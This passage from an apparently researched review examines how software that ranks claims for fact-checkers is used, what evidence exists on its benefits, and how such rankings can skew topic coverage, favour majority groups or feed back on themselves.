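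Adair and colleagues concluded that alerts work best when a person edits them first. That seems likely, but their comparison is weak. The North Carolina version had run for only about seven weeks, its readers had more personal contact with the lab, and local tweets were exactly what those readers needed. The paper also doesn't report how many fact-checks followed. Not everyone wanted a shorter list. Kiely said he always preferred more claims, and some journalists wanted a long list without the clutter.

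### Full Fact's monitoring tools

Users of Full Fact's software choose which news sites, television channels, podcasts and social media pages it monitors, and they see the results on a web dashboard. The software first removes types of claim that fact-checkers rarely pursue. Full Fact says this reduces hundreds of thousands of sentences to tens of thousands. The removed types now include predictions, which Konstantinovskiy and colleagues counted as claims in 2018.

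Nyariki (2025), in *The UK's fact-checkers are sending their AI to help Americans cover elections*, describes the dashboard's other features. Fact-checkers can search by speaker, open the original clip or post, see where else a claim has appeared and get an alert when somebody repeats a claim they have already debunked. They can also turn on a ranking by likely harm, based on Cunliffe-Jones's model. The ranking combines how wrong a claim is, how believable it sounds and how likely people are to act on it. Neither description mentions a way for users to change how much each factor counts.

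The first factor is hard to reconcile with the Full Fact team's February 2025 statement that they never ask a model whether a claim is true. The software may estimate wrongness by comparing a claim with earlier fact-checks, or the team may have changed its practice.

Full Fact (2024) reported that 45 organisations in 26 countries used its tools in 2024, but its annual review for 2025 lists only 29 organisations in 14 countries. Its website also gives an undated figure of more than 40 organisations, which probably predates this fall in numbers. These totals do not measure how often the organisations used the tools or how many articles resulted.

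Funding cuts explain at least part of the decline. Google gave Full Fact more than £1 million in 2024, directly or through related funds, then withdrew all its support. Because of the cuts, members of the Arab Fact-Checking Network lost access to the tools in 2025. More than 25 of them had used the tools in a pilot, so losing them could account for the whole decline if most were counted in the 2024 total.

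The pilot provides the most detailed recent evidence on uptake. Fifteen of the organisations answered surveys before and after using the tools, and Full Fact's *Strengthening Arab fact checking* (2026) reports the results:

| What the organisation reported | Number out of 15 |
|---|---|
| The tools significantly sped up its work and made claims easier to find | 13 |
| It could monitor more media outlets | 13 |
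| It could check speeches live and publish soon afterwards | 12 |
| It could now do live checks easily, having been unable to do them before | 7 |
| It could extract claims in under an hour | 8 |
| Full Fact's software had become its main tool for monitoring | 5 |

These answers suggest that many of the organisations found the software useful, but they do not measure how much time it saved. Full Fact evaluated its own product without a comparison group, and at least ten organisations did not complete both surveys. The comparison of times is also doubtful because the figures cover different tasks. Before the pilot, only one organisation said that media monitoring took less than an hour a day, whereas the later figure is for extracting claims from interviews and speeches, which is a smaller job.

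Members published more than 145 fact-checks with the tools' support over four months, or about one and a half per organisation per month if 25 organisations were active throughout. The total is far higher than the 11 checks from Duke's alerts, but the two figures measure different things. The Arabic tools also transcribed broadcasts, so the transcripts may have helped with some of the checks more than any ranking did.

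Rawan Damen, who leads the organisation behind the network, says its fact-checkers have returned to slow manual work because they lost the tools. She was also appealing for money to restore them, but her account fits the survey's finding that some organisations had come to depend on the software.

Full Fact now sells access through a licence. Before the 2026 US midterm elections it offered American newsrooms subsidised licences and short training sessions. It is also building a shared monitoring tool with Maldita and more than 40 fact-checking organisations across Europe. The tool looks for early signs that a narrative is spreading, so that the organisations can warn the public before it takes hold. The first version covers five languages, and Full Fact planned to extend it to more than 20 by the end of 2026.

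### Newsrooms' own tools and tip lines

Newtral in Spain and Chequeado in Argentina built software for their own journalists. Newtral's ClaimHunter searches politicians' tweets for factual claims, and Chequeado's Chequeabot searches news articles and speeches. Both tools mainly separate checkable statements from everything else, and journalists decide which ones matter.

Tools like these are not used everywhere. Hrckova, Moro and colleagues (2022) interviewed nine fact-checkers from five organisations in Slovakia, the Czech Republic and Poland for *Autonomation, not Automation*. None mentioned using ClaimBuster, Full Fact's software or the open-source tools that Latin American fact-checkers had developed to find factual statements and manage WhatsApp requests.

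Fact-checkers with WhatsApp tip lines can also rank rumours by how many people send them in. This number gives a rough idea of how many people have seen a rumour and want an answer, and it is one of the few signs of reach on private messaging apps.

A team has to recognise which messages are about the same thing before it can count them. IJNet's *5 AI-powered fact-checking tools for journalists* describes Meedan Check, a platform that collects tips from WhatsApp, Messenger, Telegram and other apps and groups similar ones. Several organisations can share the results. A team can start with the largest or fastest-growing group.

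How the software groups requests can change the ranking. Suppose 60 people ask about a false cure, 15 in each of four wordings, and 20 people forward the same picture of a flood. If the software treats each wording as a separate item, the flood picture ranks first. If it groups all four together, the cure rumour ranks first. Grouping too loosely can rank claims too high, for example by merging an accurate warning about a medicine with a false one and giving the combination a high place that neither deserves.

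Even a perfect count of requests covers only the people who use the tip line. A rumour will bring in few requests if it circulates among people who have never heard of the fact-checker, or if everybody believes it, since people mostly ask about things they doubt. Organised groups could also inflate the count, as they do with share counts.

### Meta's queue for partner fact-checkers

Meta's fact-checking programme began in 2016. The queue it sends to partners can draw on information that no outsider has. In 2021 Nakov and colleagues described a Facebook model that used users' reports and the content of replies to predict whether a post contained false information. Facebook updated the model with feedback from fact-checkers, so partners had some influence on later queues, but the company controlled the software.

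Meta's fact-checking partners rate the posts they check, according to LatamChequea (2026), a network of 47 Latin American fact-checkers. Meta then decides what to do, which can include showing a post to fewer people, adding context or notifying those who shared it.

Facebook's fact-checking partners have complained mainly about the relevance of the posts in its queue and, in Full Fact's 2020 interviews, about not knowing how Facebook ordered them. Fact-checkers in several studies thought the queue gave too much weight to posts that had already gone viral. The Central European fact-checkers whom Hrckova and colleagues interviewed found it less relevant for Slavic languages. Some of them created fake profiles that followed suspicious pages and groups, so that Facebook would recommend similar ones. They found these recommendations better than Meta's queue for locating dubious posts.

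They also relied on CrowdTangle, another Meta product, which showed how posts were performing. One interviewee used it every morning to look through lists of notorious sources. Some lists had about 800 pages. Meta closed CrowdTangle in August 2024. None of these accounts shows how many published checks began with a post in Meta's queue.

Meta announced in January 2025 that it would end the programme in the United States. It replaced the programme with Community Notes, which lets volunteers write notes on posts. A note appears only if people who usually disagree with each other find it helpful. On September 9, 2026, Meta began testing Community Notes in 16 Spanish-speaking countries in Latin America, where it might gradually replace the programme's 14 partner organisations. During the test, users other than the volunteers can't see the notes. Geo News' *Oversight Board asks Meta not to replace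 fact-checking with Community Notes* (2026) reports that Meta left out Brazil and gave no date for a full launch. The Oversight Board, which Meta funds to review its moderation decisions, urged the company not to treat the notes as a direct replacement for fact-checking.

Outside the United States, the programme was still running at that point, and the news agency AFP was checking posts for it in 26 languages. Meta and TikTok had agreed in August, under pressure from the European Union, to fact-check misinformation about Spain's border at Ceuta, according to *Meta and TikTok agree to fact-check border content after Ceuta tragedy* (Stanciuc, 2026).

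A Meta spokesperson said that Community Notes labels twice as many American posts per day as the old fact-checking programme did, but the two seem to cover largely different posts. Mantzarlis (2026), in *Meta says Community Notes is bigger than fact-checking*, looked up the Instagram posts that AFP's American bureau had checked since April 2025. He found notes on 3.0% of them, compared with 20.5% of the posts the bureau had checked on X, which runs a similar system. Mantzarlis infers that Meta's users are not concentrating on the claims that professionals choose. However, users may have written notes on more of these posts that never won enough agreement to appear, so the 3.0% may understate how much their choices overlap with the professionals'.

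### What fact-checkers ask for

After their interviews, Hrckova and colleagues surveyed 24 fact-checkers in 20 countries in the spring of 2022. The respondents' organisations made up about 62% of the active European members of the International Fact-Checking Network. For each of 13 problems, respondents said how often they did the task, from 1 (never) to 6 (several times a day), and how hard they found it, from 1 (no problem) to 5 (really needing help). The researchers then calculated

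importance = median frequency × median difficulty

A task that people do several times a day with little difficulty might score 12 (6 × 2), the same as a rarer task that they find hard (3 × 4).

Two of the biggest problems were monitoring, and searching official documents, videos and statistics for evidence. Respondents wanted better ways to filter what they monitored and to find other versions of claims they had already checked. Ten asked for a tool to collect and prioritise readers' tips on WhatsApp, and ten for one to follow trending claims on YouTube. Judging whether a claim was true was not listed as a pressing problem, because the interviewees enjoyed that part of the job.

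The formula understates the needs of small teams. A team with nobody free to monitor messaging apps will report that it seldom monitors them, and the low frequency makes the problem look minor. Larger organisations rated messaging apps and image analysis as more serious problems than smaller ones did, and Hrckova and colleagues attributed this to staffing.

For ranking, the interviewees considered effects on society more important than popularity, but they judged those effects by intuition. Most wanted a warning of what was about to spread, and one asked for a tool to "alert us when something starts to spread before it becomes viral". Hrckova and colleagues therefore suggest that software should first rank whole posts and articles, using only information available when they appear, and then look for individual claims. ClaimBuster and most later systems start with individual sentences instead.

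Liu, Das and colleagues (2023), in *Human-centered NLP Fact-checking*, asked 22 professional fact-checkers to help design tools. In each session, participants first described their work step by step. Designers then used simple visual examples to explain what language software can do, so that participants would not propose tools that nobody could build. The participants matched those abilities to the tasks where the software would help most.

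The sessions produced 11 ideas, including monitoring that adapts to each fact-checker, preparation for false claims that have yet to spread, warnings about a fact-checker's own possible biases, and help with writing articles together. Participants therefore wanted help with more than choosing claims. The ideas are designs rather than working products, so the sessions couldn't establish which ones people would keep using. Two of the researchers, Houjiang Liu and Matthew Lease, later tested the four-slider list, which resembles the personalised monitoring idea.

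### Why few organisations have adopted the tools

Researchers give two main explanations for the limited uptake. Liu, Das and colleagues blame a poor fit with fact-checkers' needs and values, and note that claim-finding tools have trouble ranking claims by what fact-checkers themselves consider worth checking. Hrckova and colleagues cite more practical obstacles from a study of mostly Nordic fact-checkers. Some did not know the tools existed, could not pay for them or had no time to learn them. Others did not understand how a tool worked or could not fit it into their routine.

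Duke's alerts support the first explanation. They were free, needed no training and arrived in an inbox that journalists already read, yet interest faded because most of the claims were of no use. Better rankings might have kept journalists interested. The Arab pilot supports the second explanation, since many organisations used the software while somebody else paid for it and lost it when the funding ended, which better rankings would not have prevented.

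Fact-checkers' finances have worsened since those interviews. Ryan counted a net loss of 23 fact-checking projects worldwide in 2025, with the number in the United States falling from 65 to 61. According to a summary of Poynter's *Fact-checkers reached more people in 2025. That didn't help their finances*, 62% of organisations surveyed reported larger audiences that year, but Meta's share of their funding fell and more of them cut staff. In November 2026, fact-checkers from 20 countries appealed to platforms, governments and funders to protect reliable information in Latin America (Verificado, 2026).

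A team that has lost staff has more reason to want a tool that helps with monitoring, but less money to pay for one and less time to learn it. In January 2026 the International Fact-Checking Network awarded 25 organisations $30,000 each to keep them going. IJNet lists Meedan Check's business plan at $400 a month plus a $150 activation fee, so a year's use would cost about a sixth of one of these grants.

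## When a ranked list improves selection and when it distorts it

A ranked list can save fact-checkers time and help them follow a wider range of sources and catch claims they would have overlooked. It can also narrow their choices without anyone noticing, since nobody reads the sentences that the software ranks too low to show. The evidence for these effects comes mostly from users' own reports, a simulation and experiments on other tasks.

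### What fact-checkers have gained

Newtral reports the largest time savings. Its chief technology officer, Rubén Míguez, said in 2022 that its ClaimHunter tool was saving 90% of the time spent on political monitoring, according to PolitiFact. The tool was then following 400 politicians' Twitter accounts. *Diverse, but Divisive* (Neumann, Lee and colleagues, 2024) cites a report that the same tool made claim selection 70% to 80% more efficient.

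The two figures may differ by more than they appear to, because if efficiency means claims found per hour, a 75% gain cuts the time per claim by only 43%. Even a 90% cut in monitoring time can save little of the working day. A fact-checker who spends one hour of an eight-hour day looking for claims would save 54 minutes, or about 11% of the day. Neither figure measures whether the journalists chose better claims.

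There is slightly more evidence that these tools help fact-checkers monitor more sources. Most of the organisations surveyed in the Arab pilot said they could follow more outlets. Full Fact also says its software found a passage of serious vaccine misinformation in a popular two-hour podcast, which saved its fact-checkers a lot of listening. But a team that publishes two checks a day will probably still publish about two if it monitors twice as many outlets. It benefits only if the new claims it checks matter more than the ones they replace.

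The best evidence that a ranked list can catch claims a fact-checker misses is a single case reported by Poynter (2018). Former senator Rick Santorum had said on CNN that an immigration proposal would have put 10 million people on a path to staying in the United States. Glenn Kessler of *The Washington Post* missed the claim when he read the transcript, then found it in one of Duke's first email alerts and published an article about it. The case is unusually clear for an anecdote because Kessler had already read the transcript. Nobody seems to have counted the opposite cases, in which a journalist reading the transcript would have caught a claim that the alert omitted.

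### What happens when people and software choose together

Nobody seems to have published an experiment comparing which claims fact-checkers choose when they have a ranked list and when they don't. Liu and colleagues came close, but they compared two ranked lists. A direct test would give two groups of fact-checkers the same transcripts and an hour to work, but give only one group the ranking. Editors would then judge the chosen claims without knowing which group had picked them.

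The closest evidence comes from experiments on other tasks. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, combined 106 experiments, published between January 2020 and June 2023, that each measured how well people performed alone, the AI alone, and the two together. Their second analysis, in *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026), was published in October 2026 and covers generative AI and an almost entirely different set of studies.

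Both analyses use Hedges' g, which expresses the difference between two averages in standard deviations.

| | 2024 analysis | 2026 analysis |
|---|---|---|
| People with AI, compared with people alone | +0.64 | +0.53 |
| People with AI, compared with whichever did better alone | −0.23 | −0.35 |

AI therefore helped people on average, but whichever was better, the person or the AI, would usually have done better alone. The second row for 2026 is based on only 171 of the 1,955 results because most of the experiments did not test the AI alone.

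The outcome depended heavily on whether the person or the AI was better at the task. In the 2024 analysis, pairs did better than either member alone when the person was stronger (+0.46) and worse than the AI alone when the AI was stronger (−0.54). One team tested this on two tasks, with the same interface and an equally accurate AI. At spotting fake hotel reviews, people were right 55% of the time, the AI 73% and the two together 69%. People identifying birds were right 81% of the time alone and 90% with the AI, which was again right 73% of the time. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task also know when to ignore the AI.

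Claim selection is probably more like the bird task than the hotel-review task. In the 2016 debates, ClaimBuster's top 50 sentences matched a given newsroom's choices only about half as often as another newsroom's list would have. If fact-checkers are the better judges, they should be able to use a ranking without following it blindly. However, combinations of people and AI did worse on average (−0.27) in tasks that involved choosing from a fixed set of options, as claim selection does.

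The comparison works best for a single debate, which a person can read in full. No fact-checker can read 100,000 sentences in a day, and the 2024 analysis left out tasks like this that people can't do alone. Without a ranked list, staff covering a whole country's media would read only a small part of it, and even a mediocre ranking might improve on that.

Vaccaro and colleagues name over-reliance as one reason combinations of people and AI disappoint. People treat the AI's suggestion as a strong guide and stop looking for more information. A fact-checker who does this with a ranked list never reads below the cut-off. Others dislike automation and ignore good suggestions.

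Dividing the work between journalists and software may help. In the 2026 analysis, combinations of people and AI did better when each handled different parts of a task. A newsroom can let software discard greetings and opinions while journalists judge importance. But this result is only a correlation, and studies that divided the work may have differed in other ways. AI agents also found the papers and extracted the numbers, and Vaccaro and colleagues checked samples of just 30 papers at each stage.

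### Sources the software does not cover

A ranking can include only material fed into the software. Duke's first alerts covered CNN alone. The lab's co-director told Poynter that CNN's transcripts were notoriously full of errors, so any source added later would probably be easier to handle. By the midterm campaign, the lab had added roughly 1,200 to 1,300 tweets a day. Its developers were also working on the Congressional Record, Facebook posts and advertisements, and other television news, but Adair and colleagues write that technical problems kept these out of the alerts. Technical convenience therefore strongly influenced which claims could reach the list.

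Newtral had a similar gap on Telegram, a messaging app with public channels. JournalismAI's case study *Newtral* describes an event during which the company's fact-checkers followed some channels and dealt with some of the false claims. The volume was so large that many people came to believe false claims the fact-checkers had not dealt with. Newtral then built FactFlow AI to monitor Telegram.

A good list may make this problem worse. If it supplies enough decent claims every morning, a busy team has little reason to look elsewhere, and the gap in coverage never becomes obvious.

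Fact-checkers interviewed for *Show Me the Work* (2025) described tip lines as one remedy, particularly for WhatsApp. A newsroom can also estimate the gap by recording where it found each claim it publishes. If 30 of its last 100 came from sources its software does not monitor, a perfect ranking could have supplied at most 70. The true gap is probably larger, because the record omits claims that never reached the newsroom.

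### The pull of the top of the list

People read a list from the top and stop when they run out of time. Suppose two equally important claims score 0.81 and 0.74, a difference well within the software's usual error, and end up in 5th and 45th place. A fact-checker with ten minutes to spare may consider only the higher-ranked one. A high rank can also look like expert advice, so even a fact-checker who reads both claims may favor the higher one.

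*Fact-Check Your Information (FYI)* (Nguyen-Truong, Du and colleagues, 2026) gives some idea of how suggestions affect ordinary readers, though it did not test list position. In the study, 22 people checked an article about the film industry. A browser extension could mark claims for them, or they could highlight claims themselves. Fifteen began with the software's suggestions, and seven looked for claims on their own first.

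Only two participants investigated only the claims the software suggested. Participants added 73 of the 161 claims by hand, so the suggestions influenced where most people started but didn't limit what they checked. Fact-checkers might behave differently, since the participants had a single article and half an hour. People can easily add claims by hand when the whole text fits on a few screens, but doing so is close to impossible when the software has hidden thousands of sentences.

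Duke had almost the opposite experience, with journalists paying less and less attention to the emails. Adair and colleagues compare this to "banner blindness", in which people ignore web ads even when they are relevant. A newsroom can thus rely too much on a ranked list, or overlook good claims because it doesn't trust the list.

Shuffling claims whose scores are too close to distinguish can weaken the effect of position and also makes it measurable. Suppose software shows its top 50 claims in a new random order to each reader. If position has no influence, the first ten places should receive about 20% of the picks. A share of 40% would mean that position strongly affects which claims readers pick.

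Fact-checkers could also choose a few claims before they open the list. One of the film article's readers did this to avoid depending on the AI. This approach loses most of the time the list would save, but for an important speech that somebody will read anyway, the list can serve as a second check, as it did for Kessler.

### Who benefits from the checks

Rankings that favour widely shared claims tend to favour large groups. A rumour that worries a million people can spread further than one that worries 50,000, even if it does no more harm to each believer. *Does AI-Assisted Fact-Checking Disproportionately Benefit Majority Groups Online?* (Neumann and Wolczynski, 2023) uses a simulation to study the size of this effect.

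They took a real network of Twitter followers and selected three communities in it: a majority with about three quarters of the users, a minority and a small group of experts. The simulation had two topics. One mattered more to the majority and the other to the minority, and both groups knew equally little about either. Each of ten runs used a random 15% of the users and went through these steps:

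1. Users post and repost claims, mostly on the topics they care about. False claims generally spread further than true ones, as in earlier research on real rumours.
2. Reading a false claim makes a user more misinformed about its topic, and reading an accurate one makes the user less so.
3. Partway through, a check-worthiness model starts to rank the claims. It multiplies its prediction of how people would label a claim by its prediction of how far the claim will spread.
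4. Fact-checkers take a fixed number of claims from the ranking at each step. If a claim is false, it disappears from the network.

Neumann and Wolczynski compared each version of the system with a run that had no fact-checking. The benefits in the table show how much less misinformed users became, with more weight on the topics they cared about. Rows can be compared only within the same group.

| Version of the system | Everyone | Majority | Minority | Majority's benefit divided by minority's |
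|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Which claims fact-checkers take** | | | | |
| The highest-ranked overall | 0.030 | 0.035 | 0.018 | 1.94 |
| The highest-ranked on each topic | 0.025 | 0.029 | 0.022 | 1.32 |
| **Which claims the model learns from** | | | | |
| The most widely spread overall | 0.021 | 0.024 | 0.018 | 1.33 |
| The most widely spread in each community | 0.034 | 0.041 | 0.022 | 1.86 |
| **Who labels those claims** | | | | |
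| Random users | 0.015 | 0.017 | 0.010 | 1.70 |
| Equal numbers from each community | 0.026 | 0.031 | 0.017 | 1.82 |
| The experts | 0.041 | 0.048 | 0.032 | 1.50 |

Taking the top claims on each topic instead of overall raised the minority's benefit by about a fifth and lowered the majority's by about a sixth. The total benefit also fell by a sixth. Whether that is a good trade is an ethical question that the simulation can't settle, and the answer depends on how much worse off the minority is to begin with.

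Treating the ratio in the last column as the goal can be misleading, because the ratio can worsen even when the minority benefits more. When the model learned from the most widely spread claims in each community, the minority's benefit rose from 0.018 to 0.022, but the ratio also rose, from 1.33 to 1.86, because the majority gained more.

Neumann and Wolczynski present these numbers as a way to compare options, not as predictions. Real fact-checks don't eliminate false claims, and real software often gets a claim's topic wrong. The advantage of expert labels needs extra caution because, under the paper's labelling formula, people with accurate beliefs are less likely to mark a false claim as check-worthy, which should have made the experts the worst labellers. Either the paper misprints the formula or the advantage has another cause.

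A newsroom could apply the main finding by reserving a few places on its list for each topic. Equal shares would be too rigid for most teams, because a quiet topic might have no good claims on a given day. Full Fact takes a looser approach by displaying each day's top claims under topic headings, which keeps smaller topics visible without obliging anyone to choose from them.

### Whose judgement of harm counts

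The people who label the training data can also tilt a ranking towards some groups' concerns. Neumann and colleagues took 160 claims that fact-checkers had already examined and asked American crowdworkers to rate, from 1 to 6, how likely each was to harm some demographic groups more than others. After quality checks, 1,592 ratings from 27 people remained, and about two thirds of the ratings came from men.

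They asked GPT-3.5 Turbo the same question and measured how far its answers were from the men's and women's average ratings, after converting everything to a common scale. On most topics the model was about equally close to both. On abortion it was much closer to the men. With one prompt, the mean squared difference was 0.86 for men and 2.16 for women, and with another it was 0.57 and 1.69. A newsroom that used such a model to rank claims about abortion by harm would have got a ranking closer to men's views than to women's.

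Asking the model to answer as a man or as a woman did not solve the problem, because the model then exaggerated the disagreement between them on most topics, including health and science, where the researchers had not expected men and women to differ much.

GPT-3.5 Turbo is an old model, and newer ones may behave differently. The comparison also relies on few human ratings. Women supplied only 61 ratings for the 19 abortion claims, about three per claim. Each of the 27 raters rated many claims, but the statistical test treated their ratings as independent, so it probably overstated how certain the differences are.

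Majority votes can hide a disagreement of this kind even without an LLM. Suppose seven men and three women label a claim about a medicine used in pregnancy, and all three women but only one man consider it harmful. The claim is then labelled harmless in the training data by six votes to four. Developers could keep the groups' answers separate, give more weight to the people a claim would affect, or recruit more of those people. Recruiting more would be the better choice if three labellers are too few to represent women.

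### When software learns from its own suggestions

Developers often improve a ranking with feedback from the people who use it. Nakov and colleagues point out that fact-checkers can report how well a score matches a claim's real worth, which helps developers tune the system. Their reports can correct mistakes about claims that fact-checkers see, but provide no information about claims the software never showed them. If the developers use editor-trace labels, those claims count as "not check-worthy" in the next round of training.

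A toy model shows how this could turn a small accident into a lasting preference. Suppose there are two topics, A and B, with equally important claims. Let s be topic A's share of the checks in the last round. After retraining, the list gives topic A the share

s² / (s² + (1 − s)²)

Squaring the shares makes the list exaggerate any learned preference. If 60% of the last round's checks were about A, A's share of the list is 0.36 / (0.36 + 0.16), or 69%. Exaggeration is plausible because a list shows only the highest-scoring claims, so if claims about A score slightly higher on average, they can take a much larger share of the top places.

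Fact-checkers take a fraction p of their checks from the list and find the rest themselves, split evenly between the topics. Topic A's share in the next round is then

p × s² / (s² + (1 − s)²) + (1 − p) × 0.5

If p is 0.8 and the starting share is 60%, the next share is 0.8 × 0.69 + 0.2 × 0.5, or about 65%. The table shows how the share changes from the same starting point for different values of p.

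| Checks taken from the list | Topic A after one round | After three rounds | In the long run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 58% | 55% | 50% |
| 60% | 62% | 65% | 72% |
| 80% | 65% | 80% | 89% |
| 100% | 69% | 96% | 100% |

The tipping point is one half. If fewer than half of the checks come from the list, the editors' own picks pull the split back to even. Above one half, topic A settles at a share of

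(1 + √(2p − 1)) / 2

which is 89% when p is 0.8. The size of the initial lead hardly matters. With the same p, a start at 51% also ends at 89%, and a start at 49% ends at 11%, so an accident in the first batch of labels can decide which topic the newsroom neglects.

The exact tipping point depends on the use of squares, and with cubes it would drop to one third. If the list copied topic A's previous share without exaggerating it, the split would drift back to even as long as editors found some claims for themselves. Developers can check for exaggeration by comparing a topic's share of the top places with its share of the positive training labels.

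They should also record whether each check began with the list. If the system in the toy model learned only from claims that editors found themselves, the list would become balanced after one round. Real editors have their own habits and will have seen earlier lists, so learning from their picks would not fully correct the ranking. Including a few randomly chosen claims on every list would add some information from outside the feedback loop.

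A topic's share of the list can grow without anything being wrong. During an epidemic, a list that shifts towards health claims is probably working well. Telling a sensible shift from a self-fulfilling one requires looking at the claims the list leaves out.

### Measuring what the list misses

Published fact-checks are a poor record of the claims a ranked list misses, because fact-checkers never saw most of the sentences the list did not show. It is more reliable to audit a random sample of those sentences, judging them by the same standard as the ones the list showed.

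Suppose software scores 5,000 sentences and shows the top 200, of which an editor considers 40 worth checking. The editor then reads a random 300 of the 4,800 hidden sentences and finds three more. That is 1% of the sample, so the estimate for all the hidden sentences is 1% of 4,800, or 48. Recall is therefore

40 / (40 + 48) = 45%

In this example, a sentence on the list is 20 times as likely to be worth checking as one left off it, but the list misses more than half of the claims worth checking. Someone who reads only the top 200 sentences would see the good claims among them but would not know about the ones the list missed.

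Three worthwhile claims in the sample are too few for a precise estimate. The 95% range for the share of worthwhile claims among the hidden sentences is about 0.2% to 2.9%. That corresponds to between 10 and 139 missed claims, so recall could be between about 22% and 80%. Even if the sample had contained no worthwhile claims, the range for recall would still include values as low as 40%.

Repeating the audit narrows the range. If the editor audited four similar days and found 12 claims in 1,200 sentences, the estimate would still be 45%, but the range would shrink to roughly 32% to 62%. At ten seconds a sentence, each day's sample would take 50 minutes. A team could run the audit once or twice a year, or whenever it changes its software.

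An editor's mistakes matter more than usual here because good claims are so rare among the hidden sentences. An editor who wrongly approves one in every hundred unimportant sentences would find about three "missed" claims in 300 even if the list had missed none. A second editor should therefore confirm each find. Mixing the hidden sentences with some from the list also helps, because neither editor then knows which is which.

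The audit can produce separate figures for each topic, language or type of speaker, to show whether the list neglects any of them. Each figure would need its own sample of several hundred sentences. The audit covers only sentences that the software processed, so it can't detect missing sources.

### Conditions that favour help or harm

Whether a ranked list helps selection more than it distorts it depends on how a newsroom uses the list. The table separates conditions that researchers have tested in some form from those supported only by reasoning.

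| Condition | Likely effect | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Fact-checkers judge importance better than the software does | Help | Tested on other tasks, where the stronger party made the difference; inferred for claim selection |
| Software filters and people judge importance | Help | Correlation across experiments on other tasks; inferred for claim selection |
| There is far more material than the team could read | Help | Inferred; users report wider monitoring, but nobody has measured the quality of their choices |
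| A journalist removes irrelevant claims before colleagues see the list | Help | Tried with one North Carolina newsroom, without a controlled comparison |
| The list reserves places for each topic | A fairer spread of benefits, with a slightly smaller total | Tested in a simulation only |
| Important claims circulate where the software does not look | Harm | Observed at Newtral; nobody has measured how much it matters in general |
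| Readers rarely go beyond the first few places | Harm | Inferred |
| A small or uniform group supplies the labels for harm | Harm to the groups it leaves out | Partly tested, with 27 raters and an old LLM; the effect on published checks is inferred |
| The system retrains mostly on claims it suggested | Harm | Inferred from the toy model |
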